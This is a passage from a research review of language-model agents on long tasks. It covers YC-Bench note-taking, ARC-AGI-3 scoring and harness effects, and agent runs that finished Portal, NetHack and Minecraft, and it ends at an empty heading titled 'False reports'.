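The evidence is also much more limited than the abstract suggests. The abstract lists comparisons with six other methods and a repeat with an open model, but the results cover only two other methods, and cost prevented the repeat. Most agents give the model a full record of its actions and observations, but neither of these two methods does, so it remains unknown whether the engine would beat an ordinary agent.

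### Taking notes and following them

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can keep their own records. An agent runs a simulated company for a year, starting with \$200,000 and eight employees. It chooses contracts from six clients, about a third of whom are dishonest. After the agent accepts a dishonest client's contract, the work at least triples, so the company almost always misses the deadline and pays a penalty. The agent sees only its last 20 turns, but it can write notes that stay in its input permanently.

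In April 2026, five of 12 models made a profit on average over three runs each. Three of them ended with more than \$1 million: Claude Opus 4.6 with \$1.27 million, GLM-5 with \$1.21 million, and GPT-5.4. These three wrote 2.7 to 10.6 notes per 100 turns, while most of the others wrote fewer than one. The paper calls note-taking the strongest predictor of success.

Notes alone weren't enough for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wrote 4.6 per 100 turns, more than GLM-5, but ended with \$103,000 on average and went bankrupt in two of its three runs. In one run, it correctly noted how to check whether a contract was feasible and decided to do one task at a time. On the next turn, it accepted four contracts without inspecting them. The paper describes this as a gap between reasoning and execution. However, the benchmark's instructions told the model to run several tasks at once when possible, so Sonnet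 may have been choosing between that instruction and its own rule.

Grok 4.20 is a clearer case. It noted that the company had enough money for one more month and should avoid a particular client. Then, with six days of money left, it accepted a contract from a different client whose contracts had always failed. Even Opus accepted work from a client it had blacklisted months earlier.

Forgetting can't fully explain why agents kept working for dishonest clients. A command listed every client's past successes and failures, and the instructions recommended using it, so an agent could see which clients' contracts kept failing without having to remember them. Yet in two-thirds of the runs, the agent's notes contained no blacklist. Many agents also assigned too few employees to honest contracts, although they could look up the amount of work and each employee's speed.

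A longer history helped only up to a point. He et al. let four models see 20, 30, 40 or 50 turns of history. Three did best with 30 turns and GPT-5.4 did best with 20. Each setting had only three runs, so the exact optimum is uncertain.

### Disagreement about the main bottleneck

The studies blame different things partly because each test can reveal only the problems it leaves in.

| Study | Models | What the agent lacks | Most prominent problem |
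|---|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues | Mainly Qwen3 and Gemma 3, up to GPT-5 | Nothing | Keeping a running total |
| Xu and colleagues | More than 15, but failures labelled only for Gemini 3 Pro | The rules | Exploration |
| Huang and colleagues | DeepSeek-Flash, Gemini-3-Flash, Qwen3.8-27B | The map | Wrong assumptions |
| Chattopadhayay and Halder | GPT-4o | Certainty about the hidden state | Acting on too little evidence |
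| He and colleagues | 12, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | The clients' honesty and most of its history | Working for dishonest clients |

The running-total task involves no exploration, so it could not reveal the main problem in OdysseyArena. Where the tests overlap, they all show that agents often fail to track the current situation accurately, whether that is a total, the room they are in or a client's reputation.

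Sinha and colleagues got better results by deleting history, while the best YC-Bench agents got them by writing more down. These remedies seem to conflict, but both keep the relevant part of the history and drop the rest, as a belief state does. The difficulty in a long task is knowing in advance what will be relevant.

The evidence on planning is the most mixed. Models planned well when they had the facts and the route was short, as in Coin Collector, where the coin was about three moves away on average. They did worse on long or tightly constrained problems. Gemini 3 Pro mostly failed at Energy Dispatch even when given the rules, and GPT-4o failed at Sokoban even when given the exact positions. Planning accounted for 24% of mistakes in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, compared with 2 of 47 runs in OdysseyArena.

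None of these studies tested the strongest models of autumn 2026, and the October study used small, cheap ones. Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 when it reasoned before answering, so the importance of the other causes may also have changed considerably.

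## Games without instructions: ARC-AGI-3, 2025–2026

OdysseyArena's agents had to discover the rules of their world, but they knew the goal. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 hand-made puzzle games, agents have to discover the goal as well. When the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation released the games in March 2026, leading models scored under 1%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness (the software around the model) and 99.9% with another, so both models and harnesses help explain the rise.

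### How the games work

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, click on a square or undo its last move. Nothing changes until the player acts. Players have to work out the rules for themselves. In a game called g50t, for example, rewinding creates a ghost that repeats the player's earlier path, and the player has to plan its route so that ghosts hold switches open.

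The foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), sets out the design rules. The games may rely only on basic knowledge, such as that objects persist, fall and bounce. They contain no letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". The games should differ from existing video games and from each other. The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

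Only 25 of the games are public. ARC Prize uses 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models, which run on their developers' servers, so some information about these games could leak. It keeps the remaining 55 games fully private for a competition.

Members of the public tried out the games in San Francisco, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of about ten players completed every level on their first attempt. This is what ARC Prize means when it says that humans can solve 100% of the games. But of the 342 attempts at the public games listed in its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, only 145 (42%) completed every level. Completion rates varied by game, from all ten players on r11l to 2 of 14 on bp35.

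### Scoring by number of actions

ARC-AGI-3 measures action efficiency, the number of actions an agent needs to complete a level compared with human players. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the agent needs $a$, the level score is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

A level the agent doesn't complete scores 0. The paper's printed formula applies the cap before squaring, which would allow scores up to 1.32, but the paper's text and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* both give 1.15 as the maximum.

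Suppose the baseline is 30 actions and the agent needs 40. Then

$$S = \left(\frac{30}{40}\right)^2 \approx 0.56$$

An agent that needed 60 actions would score 0.25. Only actions in the game count, so an agent can think for any length of time, or try thousands of moves in its own program, without lowering its score.

Later levels have more weight. In a game with $n$ levels, of which the agent completes the first $k$, the game score is

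$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

The total score is the average of the game scores. If the level in the example is the first of seven and the agent completes no others, its game score is $0.56/28$, or 2.0%.

This makes low totals hard to interpret. An agent that matched the human baseline on the first level of every public game and then got stuck would score only 3.5%. If it needed twice as many actions as the baseline, it would score 0.9%. An agent that scores under 1% therefore rarely gets far beyond the first levels, but it may still complete some of them.

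ARC Prize also stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. The paper calls the effect on scores negligible, because a solution that slow would earn at most 4% of the level's credit. But a model stopped on level 2 also cannot play the later levels, where it might have been faster.

### The human baseline changed in April

At the March launch, the baseline was the second-best human player on each level, and the cap on a level score was 1.0. ARC Prize then found that one player's lucky choice could make the baseline unreasonably strict, so on 14 April it changed the baseline to the median player and raised the cap to 1.15. The revised paper of 20 April and the September post about Astra both use the new rule, which is more lenient than the March one.

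The median includes only players who completed the level. If their number is even, it is the slower of the middle two results. Only two people finished bp35, so the baseline for its last level is the slower of their two results.

The change added only about half a percentage point to scores at the time, so it can't explain the later rise. It matters more for claims that a model has outperformed people. For example, if the second-best player needed 15 actions and the median player 24, an agent that needed 20 would score 0.56 under the old rule and 1.15 under the new one.

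### The 2025 preview and the 2026 launch

ARC Prize first tried the format in July and August 2025, with three public games and three hidden ones. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), the winning entry, StochasticGoose, was a small neural network that learned which actions were likely to change the screen. It completed 18 levels and scored 12.58%, but took 255,964 actions. A system that used a language model completed only five levels but scored 8.04%. The runner-up scored 6.71% and took about ten times as many actions as that system.

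ARC Prize concluded that random search worked too well in some of the games. For the full version, it required that random play solve a level at most once in 10,000 tries, except on some opening levels.

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported at the launch on 25 March that "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The revised paper gives scores of 0.50% for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.40% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.20% for GPT-5.4 and 0.10% for Grok 4.20. ARC Prize took this as evidence of a gap between AI that can follow instructions and AI that can explore and adapt in unfamiliar situations.

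The slogan's 100% means that some people can finish each game, while its 0.26% combines completion with efficiency. *momom2's Shortform* called the comparison "basically p-hacking" and argued that the foundation had chosen metrics that guaranteed high scores for people and punished any result below the human level. It also pointed out that the foundation had not analysed people's average score. OpenAI later estimated from the official logs that the average human tester would get 48%, which still left a very large gap in March.

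The paper also argued that the interface was not what limited the models. With a harness from a team at Duke University, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a version of the game tr87, compared with 0% without it. On bp35, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The paper concluded that the model could read the grid, and that a harness designed around a few known games doesn't carry over to others. The tr87 result does show that the model could read the grid, but it also shows that the standard harness lacked something the model needed to win.

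### Three ways to misunderstand a game

In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 runs by two models that had scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the semi-private games. Coding agents compared the models' reasoning with a written solution for each public game, and people checked the findings.

The most common failure was identifying what an action did without working out what it was for. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a bucket and dip it in paint to reproduce a target picture. By step 4, Opus 4.7 had identified that one key rotated the bucket, and by step 6 it had observed another key apply paint. It never combined the two facts into a plan, and scored 0%.

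Models also mistook unfamiliar games for familiar ones. In the game ls20, the player carries a symbol around a map and transforms it until it matches a target. GPT-5.5 treated the game as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against bricks, so it wasted its actions testing the wrong rules.

Models sometimes completed a level despite misunderstanding its rules. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while acting on the theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required it to match shapes and push them. Opus revised its click theory only to say that clicking each target would fill it, and did not complete the level.

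Players can compare a new game with an old one and still succeed. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, recorded 64 people thinking aloud as they played the public games. They found comparisons with outside knowledge in 26% of 144 successful human runs and 22% of 119 successful runs by language models with elaborate harnesses. One person took an object in bp35 for a teleport pipe from Super Mario, tried it and dropped the idea. Successful models corrected 451 of 593 mistaken conclusions about the rules (76%), and people corrected 11 of 15. People don't say everything they think, so the totals are not comparable, but the shares suggest that success depends on giving up a bad analogy in time.

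ARC Prize also noticed that Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it confidently, while GPT-5.5 often had the right idea but didn't stick to it. In the game ar25, GPT-5.5 recognised that objects moved as mirror images, but then considered Tetris, Frogger and Pong.

Part of GPT-5.5's indecision may have come from the harness. The standard harness carries a model's visible reply forward to the next turn, but the original instructions mentioned this only indirectly. Claude models wrote their thoughts in the reply, while GPT and Gemini models often returned only an action name, so no notes carried over to their next turn. ARC Prize reported the problem on 1 June 2026 in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* and made the instruction explicit. It did not retest the six earlier models, because that would have cost about \$40,000.

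The missing notes don't explain the Claude models' results, however. Opus 4.8 scored only 1.5%, although it found rules faster than Opus 4.7, completing the first level of ar25 in 24 actions rather than 136. In dc22, it won three levels, then spent about 490 actions on the fourth, going through five theories that contradicted one another.

### Agents that keep a log and write programs

The Duke team then tested a simpler harness on all 25 public games. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a log to an ordinary coding agent, a language model that can read and write files and run programs. After each action, the harness appends the action, the agent's plan and the resulting grid to a file. The agent can search this file with a program later, so it doesn't have to decide in advance what to remember.

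With up to 500 actions per game, PRO-LONG scored 42.4% with Opus 4.6 and 41.2% with GPT-5.5. Across these two models and Claude Fable 5, adding the log raised the same coding agent's score by an average of 18 percentage points. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 still scored above 20% without the log, so it only partly explains why the scores are much higher than under the standard harness. Without the log, the agent could still write notes and programs, and it kept a long stretch of recent history.

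Fable 5 scored 97.4% with a larger action budget when Fox and colleagues counted the better of two runs for each game. On one level of the game s5i5, it wrote a simulator of the game and replayed every logged action through it. It revised its rule wherever the predicted grid differed from the recorded one. This directly addresses the problem of levels won on a wrong theory, because a theory has to account for every past move and not just the win.

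The log helped in NetHack too, where an agent that kept it across five games in a row scored up to 2.2 times as high as the plain coding agent. But all five games used the same dungeon, so the agent could also look up things it had already found there.

Other teams reached similar or higher scores on the public games by having the agent write a program that models each game and use it to plan. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) reports 41.29% for GPT-5.4 and 58.12% for GPT-5.5. A team of agents with a shared memory scored 85.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026).

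According to ARC Prize, the leading entry in its 2026 competition at the end of June was The Duck, from the team behind StochasticGoose. It uses a small open model, with 27 billion parameters, that plays by writing Python. Its developers found that the model played better when it improvised than when they gave it hand-made tools. The third-placed entry also did best with all of its extra components switched off.

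### What the standard harness throws away

Before choosing an action, a reasoning model writes reasoning that the user doesn't see. OpenAI found in July that the standard harness discarded this reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had access to its past moves and short notes but not the reasoning behind them. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages.

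Suppose an agent works out on turn 10 that a lever opens a door only while a ghost stands on a switch. On turn 11, the standard harness shows it the lever, the door and its previous move. Unless the agent wrote the rule in its reply, it has to work the rule out again. If the evidence came from an early turn that the harness has since deleted, the agent may have to repeat the experiment.

Keeping the reasoning and using compaction instead of deletion raised Sol's score on the public games to 38.3% and cut its output tokens to about a sixth. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted such settings as long as they are available to all users and not made for the benchmark. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when models from different companies run with different settings.

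ARC Prize now reports results from two setups. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and leaves note-taking to the model. The Provider Adapter uses the model developer's methods for managing memory, which for OpenAI's models are retained reasoning and compaction.

### GPT-6 Astra

The table shows Astra's results on the semi-private games, as reported in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The reasoning effort setting controls how much the model thinks before it answers.

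| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | \$26,100 | \$17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | \$37,300 | \$18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | \$40,700 | \$18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | \$48,100 | \$19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | \$38,200 | \$21,300 |
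| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | \$49,800 | \$23,500 |

With the Provider Adapter, effort made almost no difference. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so the 99.9% at high effort is not evidence that high effort works better than maximum effort. With the standard harness, more effort usually helped a lot. This may be because the model has to reconstruct its understanding on every turn and can reconstruct more when it thinks longer.

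Oddly, Astra did twice as well with no private reasoning as with a little, possibly because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the standard harness keeps.

Astra's notes also help explain how it reached 62.7% when the harness discarded its reasoning. It invented a shorthand for each game to record positions, rules and unfinished plans. In s5i5, it wrote "retract10 to2" for a step shortening the colour 10 mechanism. Claude Opus 5 had already translated games into algebraic notation in July, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

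With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize now finds that once a model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected models to keep needing more actions than people even after they could finish the games.

People are still much cheaper. The run that scored 99.9% cost about \$342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its testers roughly \$13 per game attempted, plus \$5 for each game completed.

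ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, where Astra wrote its own software for each game. In the maze game tu93, it started with a route-finding program, added others for combat and for guards that move, and used another to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats these runs as a test of the model and its tools together, because the human testers had no computer to program.

### A missing ability or a handicapped interface?

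Most of the models that came before Astra scored far higher once they had better access to their own history.

| Model | Standard harness, semi-private games | With more memory or tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.20% | 41.3%, writing a program of each game |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | 42.4%, PRO-LONG |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | 41.2%, PRO-LONG |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3%, retained reasoning and compaction |
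| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9%, Provider Adapter |

The scores in the last column come from the public games, except for Astra's. The choice of games accounts for only a small part of the difference. With the standard harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, and Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% and 1.5%.

The interface clearly handicapped the models. Models that scored under 1% at or soon after the launch could do around 40% of what the public games required when they could keep records and run programs. The launch results therefore showed that these models could hardly explore an unfamiliar game while losing most of their own reasoning, not that they were unable to explore one at all.

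Some of the programs and tools in these harnesses do work that the standard test leaves to the model, and their developers could test them on the public games first. Sol's 38.3% is cleaner evidence, because OpenAI added only general settings already used in its products.

Earlier models also lacked an ability that Astra has. With the standard harness, the best score rose from 0.50% in March to 62.7% in September. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol scored 38.3% and Astra at least 96.7%, though on different sets of games. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is therefore only partly right. OpenAI's settings raised the score from 62.7% to 99.9%, but the previous model scored below the average human tester even with the same kind of settings.

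The rise can't be split into fixed shares for the model and the harness, because each affects how much the other helps. Retained reasoning added 25 points for Sol. For Astra, the Provider Adapter added 36 points at maximum effort and 81 at low effort. A harness that retains reasoning helps most when the model reasons well but takes poor notes.

Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, nearly four times Sol's score, which is strong evidence that models had improved. The comparison is not perfectly fair, because the two companies' interfaces may have kept different amounts of reasoning and the budgets may have differed. ARC Prize's testing policy limits a run to \$10,000, but every one of Astra's runs cost more.

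Practice on similar games is another possible cause. The ARC-AGI-3 paper suggests that developers had trained models, deliberately or not, on large numbers of puzzles like those in the two earlier ARC-AGI benchmarks. As evidence, it reports that Gemini 3 used those benchmarks' number codes for colours, though its instructions didn't mention them. ARC Prize forbids developers from storing the semi-private games, but they could still generate similar ones. ARC Prize's analysis of Astra doesn't discuss this possibility.

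The April paper and the June post both describe the public games as easier than the semi-private ones, and the scores of Opus 4.8 and Sol were consistent with this. But ARC Prize's current policy describes the public games as harder. According to the policy, a shrinking gap between the two sets can be a sign that models have been exposed to the semi-private games. It could also mean that different things are difficult for newer models.

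### Results since September

By 20 November, five entries in ARC Prize's *Results* besides GPT-6 had scores above 96%:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.37% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

The table doesn't identify the harness. It lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, which matches Astra's score with the Provider Adapter, so the table probably shows each model's best result. With scores this close to 100%, the benchmark can no longer separate the leading models. It also can't show how far they surpass people, because the cap gives an agent that uses half as many actions as people do the same score as one that uses 10% fewer.

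ARC-AGI-3 still separates the other models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.44%, Grok 4.7 10.05%, Claude Haiku 5.5 2.82%, and Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, 2.55%. Yet Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small scored 83.9% and 81.7% on the older ARC-AGI-2, where a model infers a rule from a few fixed examples. If the two models had comparable harnesses, being good at inferring a rule from prepared examples is not enough to find one by experiment.

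ARC Prize does not regard Astra's result as proof of general intelligence, because the games are deterministic and closed-ended and so leave out much of the complexity of the real world. In a deterministic game, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. A single observation can therefore rule out a theory for good, and an agent can check its theory against a complete log. The games have no equivalent of searching a drawer and missing the key inside. Each level also has a solution built in by a designer, and the game pauses while the agent thinks.

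Liu and colleagues suggest that future benchmarks include rules that contradict familiar expectations and rules that a player can discover only by combining many observations. They also want longer tasks in which the player has to set subgoals, run experiments and recover from failed plans.

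## Whole games finished, and what each agent could see, 2026

ARC-AGI-3's puzzles are small and change only when the player moves. In autumn 2026, language-model agents also finished three full-length games made for people: Portal, NetHack and Minecraft. These wins are evidence of different abilities, because the agents had very different kinds of help. In Portal, the agent worked mainly from pictures of the screen. In NetHack, it could look up the rules in the game's source code. In Minecraft, the agents received no images, only exact data about their surroundings, including blocks behind solid rock.

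### Playing from the screen alone

*Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) describes SIMA, a Google DeepMind agent that plays games under conditions like a human player's. SIMA receives the screen image and an instruction such as "Go to the campfire", and responds with key presses and mouse movements. It gets no data from inside the game, and the game keeps running while it computes its next action. Its training and tests cover more than ten 3D environments, from research simulators to commercial games such as Goat Simulator 3.

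Commercial games can't check whether a player has carried out an arbitrary instruction. Abi Raad and colleagues therefore used software that looks for on-screen text about a completed task, or asked people to judge recordings. In the research simulators, they could check the true state of the simulated world.

SIMA followed short, direct instructions and often failed when the situation or the wording was new. Its successor uses Gemini Flash-Lite, a Google language model, further trained mostly on recordings of people playing. According to *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025), the new agent can turn a broad goal into a multi-step plan and discuss it with the user. It still sees only the screen and uses an ordinary keyboard and mouse.

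All of SIMA 2's tests start from saved games that were not in its training data, but in a familiar game the menus, maps and items are the same as in training. The SIMA Team therefore also tested it in two games kept out of its gameplay training. One was ASKA, a game about building a Viking village. The other was Minecraft, with 50 fighting, gathering and crafting tasks. Each task had 15 starting situations, for a total of 750.

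The SIMA Team reports that SIMA 2 generalises robustly to environments it has not seen and performs far better than the 2024 agent. However, the held-out games may not have been entirely new to it. SIMA 2 had not practised moving around in Minecraft, but Gemini had learned a great deal about the game from its other training data, and the SIMA Team chose Minecraft partly to see whether the agent could use that knowledge. ASKA is a better test of unfamiliar situations because it came out only in June 2024, but it involves gathering, crafting and building, as several of the training games do.

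SIMA 2 can also practise in a new game without human recordings. One Gemini model proposes tasks, SIMA 2 attempts them, another model scores the attempts, and SIMA 2 learns from the results. After this practice, the game no longer counts as unseen. The Minecraft tests consist of separate tasks, so success in them doesn't show that SIMA 2 could finish the game.

### Three finished games

The agents that did finish whole games had more help than SIMA 2. In the table, an agent's attempts include the one that succeeded.

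| Game and agent | What the agent perceived | How it acted | Did the game wait? | Attempts | Cost at list prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portal, GPT-6 Astra | Screenshots and its character's position | Sequences of game inputs | Yes, a tool paused it | | \$571 |
| NetHack, GPT-6 Astra | The text screen with some added structure, plus the game's source code | Key presses, through a harness it wrote | Yes, the game is turn-based | 3 | |
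| Minecraft, four Gemini 4 Argon agents | Text data about blocks, creatures, health and belongings | JavaScript programs | No | 1 | about \$520 |

### Portal

Portal is a 3D puzzle game in which the player opens two linked doorways on walls, floors or ceilings, walks into one and comes out of the other. In early September 2026, an enthusiast who goes by CozyBlaze had Astra play the whole game. According to Notebookcheck, Astra had no walkthrough or scripted help.

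The harness paused Portal while Astra was thinking and gave Astra screenshots and its character's position. Astra then sent a sequence of inputs, and the game resumed only while they ran. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reports 3,336 tool calls. The full recordings last about 24 hours and an edited version without the pauses lasts about two, so the game must have been paused for most of the run. The listed cost was \$571.18, although CozyBlaze's \$200 subscription covered it.

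The character's position is privileged information, but it reveals much less than the lists of objects in many other harnesses. An agent can use it to check how far it has moved and to notice some mistakes more easily, such as pushing against a wall without moving. It doesn't reveal where the buttons are or which walls can hold a doorway. Astra had to get this from the pictures, unless it remembered the layout of the levels from its training data, which is possible because people have written many guides to Portal.

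Pausing probably helped more. When a player jumps through a doorway at speed, the view changes and the player has to react while still moving. An agent that can pause the game between inputs can take as long as it needs to work out where it is. The win is therefore good evidence that Astra can understand 3D spaces and plan in them, but it is no evidence that Astra could play at normal speed. CozyBlaze also said the run shouldn't be treated as a benchmark and that many problems remain.

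### NetHack

Astra won NetHack on 21 September 2026, after 37,140 game turns. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) describes this as, to the author's knowledge, the first recorded win by a language-model agent. Astra played a dwarven Valkyrie, the kind of strong fighter that the scripted bot AutoAscend also did best with.

Kenny had tried something similar in January, but the models struggled. In a post on 30 January, Kenny described building a new harness for NetHack and wondered whether the Amulet was now within reach. At the time, Kenny believed that a person would have to design the harness very carefully to give the model exactly the right information in the right form. In September, Astra wrote the harness, and Kenny neither wrote nor read any of the code. Astra nearly won its first game and won its third.

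The harness Astra wrote shows the terminal's text with some added structure and lets the model send several key presses at once. Batching keys saves time but is risky in NetHack, where a monster may appear after the first key and make the rest of the batch a mistake. So a batch has to stop when something changes. Code handles the more tedious parts of the game, and the agent keeps its memory in files instead of one very long conversation.

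Astra could also consult NetHack's source code. In the standard model of a partially observable world, the source code supplies the transition probabilities $T$ and the observation probabilities $O$, but not the hidden state $s$. For example, it shows how each kind of potion works, but not which kind the purple-red potion is in the current game. It also contains no map of the current dungeon, which is randomly generated, so Astra still had to explore, identify objects and keep track of what it had found. It played on Hardfought, a public server, so it also couldn't return to an earlier position after dying.

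Human players also read the source code to work out how to win, which Ryan and colleagues describe as practically a rite of passage for NetHack enthusiasts. I think this distorts the result less than a harness that reveals the map. But NetHack's rules are now written down in full, and most tasks outside games have no equivalent document. The win shows that an agent can apply a very large set of known rules for tens of thousands of turns, which BALROG's agents in 2024 could not do even with simple rules about rotten food.

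It is impossible to say how much of the improvement since January came from the model, because the model, the harness and the reference material all seem to have changed. Astra built the harness using its own knowledge, which NetHack players had supplied only indirectly, through what they had published. The usual objection to a strong harness, that people put their own knowledge of the game into it, is therefore much weaker here.

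Ryan and colleagues write that the wins by bots and AI systems so far, including Astra's, were very narrow and relied on lucky dungeons and characters suited to beginners. A Valkyrie is easier to win with than a Tourist, and three games are too few to tell how often Astra would win even with a Valkyrie.

### Minecraft through code

In *ChatGPT-6 Astra plays World of Warcraft 'blind'*, Downing (2026) reports that Astra, playing on a private server with no view of the 3D world, cleared the game's starting area for orcs in 40 minutes without dying. It navigated by reading database files and the data that the server sends to a player's computer.

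Google DeepMind's Minecraft team played in a similar way, but for a whole game. To finish Minecraft, a player has to kill the Ender Dragon, which lives in a separate world called the End. The only way in is through a portal in an underground stronghold. The player needs Eyes of Ender to find the stronghold and open the portal. Each eye is made from a pearl from a creature called an Enderman and powder from a blaze, a fire creature that lives in another world called the Nether.

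In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) put four agents into a new random world with one paragraph of instructions about the game. Like Voyager, each agent played by writing short JavaScript programs with Mineflayer's commands and reading the text that came back. A program might make the agent walk to a location and mine all the iron ore within 16 blocks.

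The agents had no prepared skills, assigned roles or plan, but their general instructions told them to check the result of every action, build reusable tools, record lessons in a shared memory and report honestly. They talked to one another through the game's chat.

The team killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes. By then, the agents had run 2,783 programs, sent 229 chat messages and died 605 times.

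| Time since the start | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | One agent proposes how to divide the work |
| 1 h 42 min | The portal to the Nether opens |
| about 5 h 30 min | The team has 15 pearls |
| 10 h 46 min | An agent calculates where the stronghold is |
| 13 h 17 min | The portal to the End opens |
| about 21 h | An agent identifies what keeps healing the dragon |
| 27 h 14 min | The dragon dies |

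Minecraft did not pause while the agents were thinking. Each player had a program running only about 40% of the time, so its character was usually uncontrolled for the other 60%. The agents partly solved this with programs that kept running in the background, such as one that kept a character afloat in water. Programs that ran past their time limit could also cause trouble, so the agents wrote a counter that made them stop themselves. Of the 2,783 programs, 1,519 used it.

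On average, each character died about once every 11 minutes. The first death would have ended a game of NetHack, but a dead Minecraft player returns to its bed and loses the items it was carrying unless someone picks them up in time. When one agent drowned with all twelve Eyes of Ender, two agents told a teammate exactly where the eyes were and when they would disappear, and the teammate collected all of them two and a half minutes before the deadline.

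### How the team found the stronghold

Mineflayer reveals the blocks near a player, including those hidden behind solid rock, which makes it much easier to find iron or diamonds. It did not reveal the stronghold, which was more than a kilometre away, so the agents had to infer its location from indirect evidence.

A thrown Eye of Ender flies towards the nearest stronghold, so one throw gives a direction but no distance. The agent janesick threw two eyes from different places, recorded their positions every 50 milliseconds and calculated where the two lines of flight would cross.

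Let the throws start at $(x_1, z_1)$ and $(x_2, z_2)$ on the map, and let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the directions of flight, each with length 1. The lines cross where

$$(x_1, z_1) + t_1 u_1 = (x_2, z_2) + t_2 u_2$$

Here $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the distances from each starting point to the crossing. Solving for $t_1$ gives

$$t_1 = \frac{(x_2-x_1)\,u_{2z} - (z_2-z_1)\,u_{2x}}{u_{1x}\,u_{2z} - u_{1z}\,u_{2x}}$$

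If the two directions are the same, the denominator is zero and the lines never meet at a single point. If they are almost the same, a tiny error in either direction moves the crossing point a long way. The agent therefore had to walk some distance between throws.

In janesick's program, one throw started at (17.5, −164.5) and had the direction (0.3237, −0.9461). The distance to the crossing works out at about 1,280 metres, so the stronghold should be near

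$$(17.5 + 1280 \times 0.3237,\ \ -164.5 - 1280 \times 0.9461) \approx (432, -1376)$$

The portal room was actually at (463, −1406), 43 metres away. Some of that difference may not be an error, since the eyes fly towards the stronghold and the portal is only one room in it.

The throws are a good example of acting to gain information. Two throws narrowed the stronghold's possible location from a huge area to a small region that an agent could search on foot. The agent had an advantage over human players because its program received exact coordinates, while they have to judge the direction of flight by eye.

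### The dragon that kept healing

The team spent more than half the run, nearly 14 hours, on the End. The dragon killed the agents 69 times. Between attempts, the agents read the dragon's internal state from the game, including a number for its current behaviour, and wrote rules for themselves, such as not waiting on the platform where players arrive and approaching the dragon only while it was perched.

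Sometimes the dragon got stuck. The agents found that it would reset if no player was in the End, so at one point all four jumped into the void, dying within six minutes of one another and respawning at their beds in the ordinary world. Human players use this shortcut too. Some of the 605 deaths were therefore deliberate.

The main obstacle was that the dragon's health kept returning to full. About 21 hours into the run, the agent auratian pointed out that ten crystals on top of tall pillars were the cause. It also worked out that a player could destroy them without a pickaxe by stacking dirt to climb up beside a pillar, punching the crystal and digging back down by hand. The team destroyed all ten over the next four hours and 40 minutes, and the dragon died 39 minutes later. The agent that struck the final blow had 2.5 of its 20 health points left.

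The result is less impressive as a discovery because the model had very likely seen in training that the crystals heal the dragon. Guides to Minecraft explain this, and Faldor and colleagues say that Gemini 4 Argon knows a great deal about the game. Yet the agents fought for nearly eight hours before acting on the fact. This looks like the gap between knowing and doing that BALROG found in NetHack, though these agents eventually overcame it, which they had time to do because death wasn't final.

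### False reports

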